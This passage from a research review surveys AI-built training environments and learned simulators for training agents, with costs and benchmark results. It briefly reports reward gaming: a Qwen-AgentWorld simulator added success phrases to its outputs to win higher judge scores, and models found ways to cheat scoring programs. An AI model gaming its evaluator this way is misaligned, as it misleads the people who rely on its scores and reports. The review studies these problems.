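Greenblatt compared these prices with the cost of training. A long attempt at a hard software task might cost $0.10 to $1 in computing, and a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts, so training on one task would cost $10 to $1,000. He suggested that a company could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the computing to train with it. At the top of his range, one pass through 10 million environments would cost $10 billion, a third of OpenAI's estimated budget for the year. A company with money for that many environments might therefore do better with fewer, higher-quality ones.

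Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) of Mechanize made a stronger version of this argument in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, one training run costs

*0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480 per task*

If the company uses each task in five runs, computing costs $2,400 per task, so saving money on a task makes little sense if a bad one wastes that computing. They predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on automatically generated ones.

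Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it benefits if customers believe this. Its estimate is also high partly because it uses the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, $7.50 per attempt, whereas Greenblatt assumed at most $1. Most of the prices Barber and Denain collected were lower than Mechanize predicted. Still, the reasoning applies to environments that AI builds. If an environment costs almost nothing to make, nearly all the money goes to training with it, and faulty tasks become the main expense.

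### Why attempts have to be repeatable

A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, yet models have been slow to improve at computer use. Dwarkesh Patel blames this partly on the difficulty of repeating attempts on live websites. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he calls the missing property "grindability", which means that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that responds the same way each time. Amazon, for example, would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its site.

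Identical copies also keep luck out of the comparison between attempts. Suppose eight agents try to book a room on a live hotel site and the first one takes the last room. Training then reinforces whatever that agent did, although it succeeded only because it arrived first. If each agent had its own copy of the site with one room left, differences in score would come from the agents' own choices.

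Patel's solution is to copy common applications such as Slack and Gmail, but he says this is currently very labour-intensive. He predicts that AI will get much better at using computers once it can build very accurate copies itself. He adds that rebuilding a whole application would also be good coding practice for the AI.

### AI-made clones of websites

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system that provides a small test of that prediction. A coding agent running GPT-5.2 gets screenshots of a real website and writes a working copy with its own pages, server code and database. The agent also writes scripts to start and reset the site, then clicks through the copy in a browser to find and fix faults.

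The coding agent also gives the clone a programming interface for querying the database directly. A language model writes the tasks, and each comes with a program that uses this interface to find the answer. One task is to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program runs the search, which confirms that the task is possible, and stores the name and price it finds. The agent in training must find the same answer using only the web pages.

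A clone took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including its tasks. A human-made copy costs $20,000, over 5,000 times as much. But 39 of 136 websites failed, often because the coding agent had left out something basic, such as a script to start the server. Four graduate students tested a sample of the results and found that about 90% of functions worked, although search worked only 81% of the time, and that 90% of the tasks were possible. The automatic judge assessed success correctly in only 76% of cases. Its errors occurred mostly because a reset could fill the database with different random records while the judge kept the old answer. Chae and colleagues say that running the checking program again fixes such errors.

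They trained two small models on successful attempts from 97 clones, using ordinary fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They then tested both on WebArena-Lite, which has five self-hosted sites, and on 220 tasks from Mind2Web-Online, which uses live websites.

| Model | WebArena-Lite before | After | Live websites before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
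| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 24.5% |

Neither model had trained on clones of the test sites, so practice on clones helped with unfamiliar real websites. Results generally improved with more clones. This supports the direction of Patel's prediction, but both models still failed more than three-quarters of the live tasks. On the hardest of those tasks, Llama improved from 0% to 14%, while Qwen fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Llama also did almost as well on live websites (24.1%) after training on a collection of existing datasets, though Chae and colleagues think those data overlapped with the test.

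The experiment used small models, and its clones fell well short of the very high fidelity that Patel had in mind. A stronger test would train a leading model on thousands of clones and compare it with one trained on the same number of human-made copies.

### Agent World Model

VeriEnv needs a real website to copy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, Agent World Model, starts with only the names of 100 popular websites and uses GPT-5 to invent complete applications in six steps:

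1. Scenarios. GPT-5 expands the 100 names into descriptions of 1,000 applications, such as online shops and travel services. Filters remove near-duplicates and keep applications in which users create and change records instead of just reading pages.
2. Tasks. GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each application, or 10,000 in total. An agent must be able to complete them by calling tools, without clicking on a page, and the user has already logged in.
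3. Database. GPT-5 works out what information the tasks require, designs the tables and fills them with sample records. The average application has 18.5 tables and 129 records.
4. Tools. GPT-5 first specifies the tools an agent can call and then writes the code behind them. An application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code on average.
5. Checking code. For each task, a program compares the database before and after the attempt and reports the relevant changes. GPT-5 reads this report and the record of the attempt, then decides whether the agent succeeded. Full success earns 1 and partial success 0.1.
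6. Repair. The system runs the generated parts as it goes. If one crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. Most parts worked the first time.

The whole process cost about $57 per 100 samples, or 57 cents per application if a sample means one application. Specifying the tools was the largest expense, at almost $24 of that.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on 526 of the environments and 3,315 tasks. They tested the models on three outside benchmarks: BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls the right functions; τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services.

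| Benchmark | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, although none of the environments imitated a benchmark. But the gains were much smaller on work that resembles a real job. On BFCLv3, the middle model's score rose from 53.6 to 80.3 on tasks with few tool calls, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 on tasks with many. On MCP-Universe, which uses real services, even the best model failed seven tasks in eight. The middle model also got worse at recognising when no available tool fitted a request, probably because the training reward always favoured calling a tool.

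The smallest model became much worse after training on only ten environments, but it improved with 100 and improved further with 526. This fits the easy paths hypothesis, although the tests all involved using tools, as the training did.

Two other AI models inspected 100 of the environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%, mostly in unusual cases such as missing values. These bugs made 11.5% to 14% of the tasks impossible. If training cost Mechanize's figure of $480 per task, impossible tasks would waste an average of $55 to $67 for every task in the set, about a hundred times what an application cost to build. A company could then afford to have people check the tasks fairly carefully. When Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the environments, nearly all of the code ran, but 89% of the environments still contained bugs. Both models date from 2025, and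 newer ones may do better.

The scoring also depends on a model's judgment. The smallest model scored 51.9 on BFCLv3 when trained on GPT-5's verdicts without the database report, 55.7 when trained on the checking code alone, and 64.5 when trained on the two combined. The combination did better because the judge could override the code's result when the code had failed for technical reasons. Different judges usually agreed in repeated tests, which suggests their verdicts are consistent but doesn't show that they are correct.

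### Other generators

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built *ClawEnvKit* to generate environments for agents such as OpenClaw, which work with a user's email, files and online services. A user asks in plain language for, say, ten email tasks of medium difficulty. One AI model breaks the request into actions, objects and constraints. A second writes the task, the data and the scoring rules, using simulated services from a library. A third checks that the task covers the whole request and can be completed. The system made 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each.

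ClawEnvKit's scoring relies partly on the services' own logs, so an agent gets no credit for claiming to have sent an email that it didn't send. A model judge can still contribute up to 55% of the score. Li and colleagues used the environments to benchmark existing agents. The environments' low cost and clear instructions don't show that training on them would improve a model.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built *AutoEnv* to make small game worlds rather than copies of software, at an average of $4.12 each. In some, the rules contradict ordinary language, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. AutoEnv tests each world with a stronger and a weaker model and discards it if the weaker one consistently scores higher, because skill then seems not to affect the score. Of 100 themes, 65 produced worlds that passed all the checks. Zhang and colleagues also tried automatic methods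 of improving an agent, such as rewriting its prompt. Methods that added about 8 points on six worlds added only about 3 on all 36 worlds in the final set, so a varied set of inexpensive worlds can expose weaknesses that a narrower set would hide.

| System | What it makes | Cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv | Clones of real websites | $3.60 each | 29% of sites failed; judges were wrong in 24% of sampled cases |
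| Agent World Model | Invented applications | About 57 cents each | At least 11.5% of tasks impossible |
| ClawEnvKit | Tasks in imitation office services | About 8 cents each | A single model call decides whether a task is possible |
| AutoEnv | Game worlds | $4.12 each | Little resemblance to actual work |

### What the copies leave out

A low price doesn't show that an environment is realistic. One researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that people tend to "vibe code a buggy website" (have AI write it without much checking), and that many of the resulting environments are useless. Even copies without bugs differ from real workplaces in several ways.

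Missing logins are the easiest difference to fix. Agent World Model leaves logins out because a person usually handles them, while VeriEnv's clones have sign-up and login pages that worked in about 95% of tests. Faults are also easy to add. ClawEnvKit makes 25% of calls to its services fail at random and measures how often the agent recovers. Agent World Model has no planned faults. This may matter a lot, because a failed first call lowered models' scores by about 30 points in the stress test described earlier. Random failures are still simpler than a real outage, in which several services may fail together for an hour.

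Other people are harder to imitate. In Agent World Model, the database changes only when the agent calls a tool, so no colleague edits the same record and no other customer buys the last item while the agent is comparing prices. Human builders have begun to add such events. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine Slack, a browser and a code editor, where a message asking for a change can arrive halfway through a task. A developer can keep the environment repeatable by sending the same message in every attempt. But someone has to know what colleagues typically ask for, and a fixed message doesn't react to what the agent has done.

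A clone made from screenshots also goes out of date as the real site adds products and changes its layout. Making new clones regularly would cost very little at VeriEnv's prices. Sites that depend on large media files, such as video sites, are harder to clone, and Chae and colleagues suggest using placeholders for those files.

The least visible omission from Agent World Model's environments is clutter. Agent World Model writes the tasks first and then creates only the tables and tools they need. Real business software has grown over years and is full of old fields, duplicate records and functions that nobody in a given job uses. An agent working in that software has to find out which parts matter, but in these environments it can assume that nearly everything it sees is there for a reason. An AI could add clutter, but it would need examples of real company systems to make the clutter realistic.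 micro1's planned spending on company data suggests that such examples are valuable and hard to get.

### Changing an environment to suit the learner

Another approach, used in *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026), has AI adapt an environment that people have already built. An AI system studies a model's successes and failures on a task, identifies a weakness, and then changes the task by altering the starting situation, restricting what the model may do or see, or joining the task to another one. In a household task about putting a clean mug on a desk, for example, the system might hide the mug in a drawer so that the model has to search for it. The system then runs the model on the new version and revises the task if it is too easy or impossible.

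The original human-made verifier still scores the basic task, which avoids the weakest part of fully generated environments. Agents that learned from the adapted environments scored up to 9 points higher on unseen tasks by collecting reusable skills, and up to 6.5 points higher with reinforcement learning. On software bugs, they kept improving as the number of environments grew, while agents that used the original environments or fully generated ones levelled off. But the method can only rearrange what the original builders included, so it extends human work rather than replacing it.

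In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a summary of its failures after each stage of training and chooses new settings for the program that generates its next tasks. It did better overall than models trained in fixed environments. The partly trained model was also better at choosing settings than the original model, so learning the task seems to have helped it diagnose its own weaknesses. The tasks were puzzles about crossing a frozen lake. People had written the generator, so the model was adjusting an existing environment, unlike the models that wrote their own reasoning puzzles.

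### AI-built environments in production

AI companies already train on environments that AI helped to build, most clearly in coding. Cursor, for example, used an agent to set up codebases for Composer. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Wang and colleagues write that DeepSeek also generated thousands of executable environments for more general agents.

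Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public system that they expect resembles what the large companies do. It starts with 450,000 changes that developers made to real projects. A language model works out how to install each project, and the system runs its tests. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the developer's change, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing else breaks. After all the filters, 21,336 tasks remain, or about 5% of the original changes. A related method, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each project by having a model introduce new bugs. In both methods, AI assembles the tasks, but people wrote the code and most of the tests for other purposes.

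Some companies have gone beyond software and trained models on work that has no automated tests. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (October 2026) describes a model trained on synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, such as writing a memo about a possible investment. Each task has its own scoring scheme, because no simple program can grade a memo. The model scored an average of 4.1 points higher than its base model, GLM-5.3 Flash, on six benchmarks of office work. It also beat Claude Fable 5 on the company's own set of tasks, at about a sixtieth of the cost. That comparison is weaker evidence than the benchmark average, because the company designed both the training tasks and the test and may have made them similar.

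People still do much of the checking. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that humans produced most grading criteria and AI companies were mainly buying human-made data, though a few firms were trying to automate the criteria. OpenAI was building its own team of human data workers. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a scoring program needs many rounds of testing before models stop finding ways to cheat it. In 2025, Greenblatt thought AI would struggle to build good environments mostly by itself. Plato's plan to pay professionals suggests that human knowledge of the job was still worth buying in October 2026.

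Checking whether a task can be solved is especially difficult to hand over to an older AI. When a model fails every attempt at a task, the task may be very hard or impossible. Barber and Denain report that a developer can find out which by asking a second person to solve it without seeing the answer. An older AI can't do the same for tasks beyond its own ability, which are the tasks its successor most needs. It can avoid the problem by starting from a known solution, as in Cursor's deleted-feature tasks, where the original code proves that the feature can exist. VeriEnv's checking programs similarly find the answer in the database first. For a legal strategy or an investment memo, the AI has no finished answer to start from unless an expert supplies one.

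## Language models that simulate the environment

Every environment in the previous section runs on code that a person or a model had to write. A learned simulator replaces that code with a second model, which predicts how the environment would respond to each action. The agent in training practises on these predictions. If this works well enough, an AI could train its successor in settings that nobody knows how to program.

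### How a model stands in for software

Suppose the agent types a command into a terminal. No computer runs it. Instead, the simulator reads a description of the machine, everything that has happened so far and the new command, then writes the output a real terminal would probably have shown. The agent reads this text and types its next command. When the attempt ends, a judge scores it and training proceeds as usual. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), write each prediction as

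*ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ)*

where *c* is the description of the setting, *o₁…oₜ* are the responses so far, *a₁…aₜ* are the agent's actions and *f* is the simulator. The description can include instructions. In one of the team's examples, the machine has only 2 GB of free disk space, so a large software package has to download fully and then fail to install. A developer can create this situation by writing a few sentences.

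Simulating the environment with a language model can provide practice in settings where real practice is impossible, such as irreversible operations and private company systems. But nothing guarantees that the simulated world stays consistent. In Agent World Model, a database records that an order was cancelled, and every later query reads that record. A learned simulator usually has only the transcript, so the cancelled order may reappear forty turns later. The simulator may also return different results for the same command in two attempts, so one attempt may do better than the other by luck.

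### Two hours of Atari

Learned simulators are older than today's language models. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described EfficientZero, a program that uses one to learn an Atari game from two hours of play. Across the benchmark's games, its mean score was 194% of the human score and its median was 109%. An earlier program, DQN, reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much play.

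EfficientZero learns a model of the game while playing it. Before each real move, it uses this model to predict where many sequences of moves would lead and favours the promising ones. The search results also become training targets, which improves the program's first guess at a good move. Patel describes this as playing dozens of simulated games for each real step, although the search follows each line of play for only a limited number of moves and then estimates the rest.

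In two hours of play, the game's score provides little feedback to learn from, so Ye and colleagues added another source. After each move, training compares the predicted next state with one computed from the real next frame. This comparison covers hundreds of numbers, while the score is a single number. To reduce the damage from errors that build up in long predictions, EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that a motionless player will soon lose the point, but hard to predict the exact frame.

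An Atari game is much easier to model than an office. The player has a joystick and a button, the rules never change, the screen shows most of what matters and the game keeps score. An office worker can send any message to anyone, and the response depends on things the worker can't see, such as a colleague's workload or a client's budget. Two hours of play also cover most of the situations that can arise in a simple game, which is not true of two hours in an office.

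### Patel's "dreaming"

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel suggests that a deployed model could build practice environments from what it encountered at work. The model would try alternative strategies in them, and training would change its weights to reinforce the strategies that succeeded. Patel doubts that a model can acquire new skills by leaving itself notes instead. Patel imagines a "/dream" command for this process, which would use far more computing power than the "/compact" command that some coding tools have for condensing a long session into a summary.

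If dreaming worked, it would be a fourth way to turn computing power into ability, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking during use. A model could get a huge amount of practice from a week of real experience. Patel calls the idea speculative because the world is much harder to simulate than a game. Code could simulate some parts of the environment, such as a company's booking system, but simulating the company's customers would probably require a learned simulator.

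### How agents trained in simulators perform in real environments

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) directly compared practice in simulated and real environments. Its system, DreamGym, uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the simulator. The simulator leaves out details that don't affect the task, so a shop page becomes a plain list of products instead of raw web code. Before each prediction, it looks up similar recorded steps and reasons about what the action would cause. It also decides whether the agent succeeded and writes harder variants of tasks that the agent only sometimes completes.

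The table shows average success rates in the real environments for three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with GRPO.

| Training | Shopping (WebShop) | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Websites (WebArena-Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the real environment | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Simulator only | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Simulator, then 5,000 real steps | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

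Practice in the simulator was about as good as direct practice for shopping and somewhat worse for household tasks. It was better for websites, but direct training there was at a serious disadvantage because Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at once and the benchmark misjudged some attempts. The combination in the last row did best on shopping and household tasks, with a sixteenth as much real practice.

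Chen and colleagues count the simulator-only agents as using no real data, but this excludes the recordings used to train the simulator. The recordings covered 3,600 to 5,200 attempts per environment. At around ten steps each, that is perhaps 36,000 to 52,000 real steps, roughly half as many as the directly trained agents used. However, many of these recordings already existed, and the simulator trained on them can be used to train any number of agents.

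*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes simulators with up to 397 billion parameters, trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, codebases, phones, websites and other software. During training, the simulator learned to game its score by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which led the model judging them to score them higher. The team countered this partly by using programs to check some of the predictions.

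The results for agents depended on how the team used the simulator. When the simulator had no special instructions, practice in its simulated office tools lowered an agent's score on one real benchmark, Tool Decathlon, from 32.4 to 31.5, and raised it on another, MCPMark, from 21.5 to 24.6. The team then gave the simulator a summary of the hidden state, such as the database contents, and told it to inject errors and withhold intermediate results. With these changes, the agent scored 36.1 on Tool Decathlon and 33.8 on MCPMark. The team concludes that a simulator needs a detailed starting state to be useful.

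For web search, the team invented fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. One example is a future in which 430 people have moved to Mars. The agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory, so it has to search, and it can't mistake the invented facts for real ones. After training in these worlds, an agent with 35 billion parameters scored 50.3 on a test of real web research, up from 34.0. When trained with a live search engine instead, the same agent scored 45.6.

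Simulated search results worked better than real ones here because the team designed them to teach a particular habit. They contained hints but not answers, so the agent learned to open the pages, and the number it opened per attempt rose from 2.5 to 4. Real search results often contain enough information to answer without opening a page, and the agent trained on them opened fewer pages than before. The comparison covers only the first 60 steps of training, and shortened results from a live search engine might have taught the same habit. The comparison is still good evidence for the weak claim, because the simulator's departures from reality were deliberate and useful.

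In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), Darshan Deshpande of Patronus AI used a different type of simulator, the masked diffusion model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't take account of details that come later in a response. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. If a delivery's arrival date is fixed, for instance, the model can fill in the earlier fields to match. Deshpande trained these simulators on 239,403 recordings from nine environments, then used one with 8 billion parameters to train small agents for three environments that were not in the recordings.

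In ALFWorld, the smallest agent's success rate rose from 5.7% to 53.6%. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, another agent's rate rose from 3.3% to 48.4%. Such low starting rates suggest that the agents barely knew how to use the interface, so part of the gain may come from learning that. Deshpande did not report results for the same agents trained in the real environments. Agents trained with a conventional 27-billion-parameter simulator, which learned from the same recordings, scored 5.3 points lower on average than those trained with the diffusion model. One likely reason is that the conventional simulator provided less variety. In 47% of its groups of attempts, every attempt got the same score, so the agent learned nothing from them, compared with 35% for the diffusion model.

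Both types of model became less reliable as attempts got longer. The diffusion model passed 96.8% of checks on the simulated state in the first five turns and 91.7% after turn 25, while the conventional model's pass rate fell from 96.1% to 89.4%. The diffusion model also garbled access keys and lost track of its position in lists that ran over several pages.

### EnvSimBench

These agents' success doesn't show whether the simulators were accurate. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately language models could simulate 400 single steps from 167 small software environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. Each model received the complete state before the step, the agent's tool call and the code behind the tool, and had to predict the message the tool would return and every change to the stored data. Liu and colleagues ran the real code to get the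 correct answers and counted the predicted state as correct only if all of it matched.

This test is easier than simulating an environment in practice, because the model is given the state and the rules. The seven models still got the whole state right in only 32.5% to 42.3% of cases. They were almost always right when nothing should change, but were right in only 10% to 23% of cases when something should. The pattern is clearer in a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes.

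| Changes to the stored data | Whole state correct | Message correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 24–100% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 23–56% |

The partial recovery at seven changes seems to come from repetitive updates, such as blocking a run of consecutive dates in a calendar. Letting the models reason before answering helped little, and accuracy on steps that changed something stayed below 25% in the original set. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have overtaken, so current accuracy may be higher.

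The errors were of several kinds:

- Missing side effects. When a step should have added a new record, such as a log entry, the models often left it out.
- Invented rules. One call added three wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them because of supposedly invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, which is an ordinary latitude. A fourth called them duplicates from within the same minute, although they were more than 11 days apart.
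- Invented content. Asked to simulate an analysis of Toyota's shares, DeepSeek-V3.2 added one for Sony.
- Ignored facts. The same model refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state it had just received listed the task as in progress.
- Unpredictable values. Some fields record the exact time at which the code runs, which no model could know.

The last kind makes the test harsher than it should be. Between 23% and 28% of the failures on steps with three or more changes involved such a field. But even if all of these failures counted as correct, accuracy on those steps would be only about 30% to 42% for the six models with a published breakdown.

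The most worrying errors for training are those the agent can't see. In four of the models, at least half of the failures on steps with three or more changes came with a correct message to the agent. The agent would read that its booking had succeeded while the simulated records were wrong, and might fail twenty steps later for a reason it couldn't discover. At these rates, errors would compound as described earlier and soon corrupt any task that requires many updates.

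Liu and colleagues did not train any agents, so EnvSimBench doesn't measure how much damage these errors do. They did train a 4-billion-parameter simulator, which got 45.3% of states right, more than any of the larger models. When they used it in a system that builds practice environments, 204 environments passed the quality check instead of 191, at less than a tenth of the cost. They acknowledge that the check overlaps with the simulator's training data, which makes this gain weak evidence.

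DreamGym's results suggest that inaccurate simulators can still be useful for some tasks. A shopping agent mostly needs plausible search results and a fair grade at the end, so a wrong value in a hidden database table may never affect it, but an accounting agent would depend on that table throughout its task.

### Can a model simulate what it does not understand?

The circularity objection applies the sceptics' catch-22 to simulators. If a model can't predict how a negotiator would react to a low offer, it can't give its successor realistic practice in making one. The successor will learn to deal with the model's inaccurate predictions instead. The invented rules in EnvSimBench are a small example. The models had the code, but their predictions followed common assumptions about how such software behaves.

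*Qwen-AgentWorld* also supports the objection. Factual accuracy was the simulators' weakest point throughout training. Search was the hardest kind of environment to simulate, with a best score of 38 out of 100, compared with about 70 for office tools. Agents trained with a general-purpose model as the simulator improved by 1.3 points on one test and not at all on another, while those trained with the specially trained simulator improved by 4.3 and 7.1. Training a model only to predict an environment's responses also made it a better agent, raising its score on a test of terminal work from 33.3 to 39.6. Simulating a setting and acting well in it seem to rely on much of the same knowledge, so a model that doesn't understand a job will probably be bad at both.

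The usual reply is that recordings of real work can supply the missing knowledge, and that a small amount may be enough. Agents trained in DreamGym's simulator succeeded in over 50% of shopping tasks when the simulator had only 10,000 recorded steps to learn from, compared with 64% for the full system. Real data can also correct the agent afterwards, as the 5,000 real steps did. The Qwen team expanded a small pool of recordings into 4,000 simulated environments for agents that handle email, files and scheduling. Training in those environments produced the gains of 4.3 and 7.1 points.

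However, a few recordings do not correct every kind of error. Liu and colleagues trained their small simulator on 6,230 examples, and its accuracy rose from 29.5% to 45.3%. About three-quarters of that gain came from learning to predict no change when nothing should change. On steps with three to six changes, accuracy rose only from 22.5% to 23.5%.

A "small amount" of data is also harder to collect for some kinds of work than for others. Five thousand steps are about 500 shopping trips, which a program can make quickly, but 500 company takeovers would take years to record, and the companies would probably want to keep the details private. All the systems above simulated software or games that researchers could record freely. The reply therefore works well for office software, but nobody has shown that it works for negotiations.

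It is also uncertain whether a simulator can train a successor more capable than itself. In these experiments, the simulator was usually at least as large as the agent. When the Qwen team trained an agent as large as their biggest simulator, the agent's search score rose by only 3.9 points, from 70.1 to 74.0, although it had less room to improve. A simulator doesn't need all of an agent's skills, since simulating a shop's website is easier than choosing the right product. But a stronger agent will try things that the recordings don't contain.

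### The big world hypothesis

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reject this whole approach. In an October 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so their interest in the question is commercial as well as scientific.

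Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their 2024 version, which holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They expect this to remain true however much computing power grows. If so, no agent or simulator can contain the whole world, and each has to rely on approximations and keep updating them. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, add that a small agent in a big world has to choose which information to take in, keep and discard. The opposing view is that models trained on enough data converge on the same picture of reality. An agent trained in a simulator based on that picture could then start working in the real world immediately.

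The experiments suggest that synthetic practice can work. Agents that practised in fictional worlds got better at real web research, and agents that practised in DreamGym's simulated shop did about as well as those trained in the real one. A simulator needs to be accurate only about the parts of the world that affect the task, as EfficientZero's model was.

There is more support for the hypothesis itself. If the world is too large and changeable to simulate, simulators should do worst in the broadest, fastest-changing environments, and search was the hardest case. Agents should also benefit from real experience after simulated practice, as they did in two of DreamGym's three environments. Dreaming, as Patel describes it, would also fit the hypothesis if the model kept rebuilding its simulation from new experience.

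None of these experiments tests whether a simulator goes out of date, which is Sutton and Javed's main concern. The shop in WebShop has a fixed set of products, and the household tasks never change. A better test would be to build a simulator from one year of a company's customer-support records, train an agent in it, and measure the agent's performance in each month of the following year. If Sutton and Javed are right, performance would fall steadily unless the company kept updating the agent. If a few hundred new records a month were enough to prevent the fall, training could remain mostly simulated, with only occasional contact with the outside world.

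## Designing a better learning algorithm on artificial tasks

An agent that picked up a new job as quickly as a person does would not need an accurate simulation of that job beforehand. It could practise on something else and learn the job on arrival. Forethought bases its main argument against a data bottleneck on this possibility, and Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, made the same case to Transformer. It runs roughly as follows:

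1. Trained models transfer poorly.
2. Learning algorithms transfer well. If an algorithm works in one domain and doesn't look specialised to it, it will probably work in very different domains.
3. A far more sample-efficient algorithm than today's is possible, because people already learn from so little.
4. Once AI has automated AI research, it can find such an algorithm inside a data centre by testing candidates on digital tasks and a few real ones.
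5. An AI with that algorithm can learn a real job from about as much experience as a person needs, which companies could collect in months.

Both sides accept that trained models transfer poorly, and whether anyone can collect the real experience at the end is a separate dispute. The argument for avoiding realistic training environments depends on the three claims between these two. If those three are right, AI can do nearly all of the research on artificial tasks and needs only a small amount of real experience, late in the process.

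### What the examples of transfer show

Forethought gives three examples of learning algorithms that transferred between tasks. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess and Go. Researchers developed the Transformer architecture for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for hunting on the savanna but can also do string theory.

AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind had to train a new network for each game, even though the games are similar. In all three, two players take turns, both see the whole board, the rules are fixed and the result is clear. Each network also needed an enormous amount of practice in a perfect simulator, and no such simulator exists for a task like arguing a lawsuit.

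The Transformer is a better example because it works on text, pictures and motor commands, which are very different kinds of data. But developers had to convert each into a form the network could process and collect a large dataset of it. Robot models that use the design still don't learn quickly. Even those that start from an already trained network can need hundreds of demonstrations to learn a tabletop task, as in the simulator experiments described earlier.

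Only the human example involves a learner that needs little experience in a new field. Forethought finds it striking because evolution did not select for an algorithm that would work outside its original setting, whereas AI companies can measure transfer and select for it. However, humans evolved in a real environment, the savanna, where they had to cooperate, bargain, spot liars and wait months for results. Digital tasks tend to leave these things out. People also designed modern work, and the schools that prepare for it, to suit human minds. The example shows that a general learner can come out of a narrow but real environment, but it is weaker evidence that one can come out of an artificial environment.

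Reinforcement learning algorithms have usually needed a lot of adjustment to work in new domains. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, researchers often use specialised algorithms for continuous movement, image inputs, rare rewards or board games. Resetting an algorithm's hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, to move from video games to robotics takes considerable expertise and computing power. The paper introduces Dreamer, a general algorithm intended to avoid this adjustment. An automated researcher could do the tuning itself, but it would need repeated trials in the new domain, which are easier to run in a game than in a hospital.

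### How far models are from human learning

Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. In Transformer, Davidson gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. The comparison is slightly unfair because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects and people move. But this suggests that artificial practice could prepare an AI as those years prepared the teenager.

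Forethought sees four ways to close the gap. AI could improve the algorithm that trains a network from scratch, though Forethought is unsure this will reach human sample efficiency because nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. AI could also supplement a small amount of real data with synthetic data, or search for an entirely new paradigm. Finally, it could improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its context without changing its weights. Forethought expects this last approach to work, probably with models that represent their intermediate thoughts internally in a richer form than words.

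In-context learning blurs the distinction between models and algorithms, because the trained weights carry out the learning algorithm, and trained weights transfer poorly. Training on code might produce a model that learns quickly from new code but slowly from a new client. Forethought acknowledges that in-context learning is an in-between case. The earlier experiment, in which skill at using a teacher's comments carried over from mathematics to code, is encouraging, but those two subjects are closely related.

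### Better algorithms or better data?

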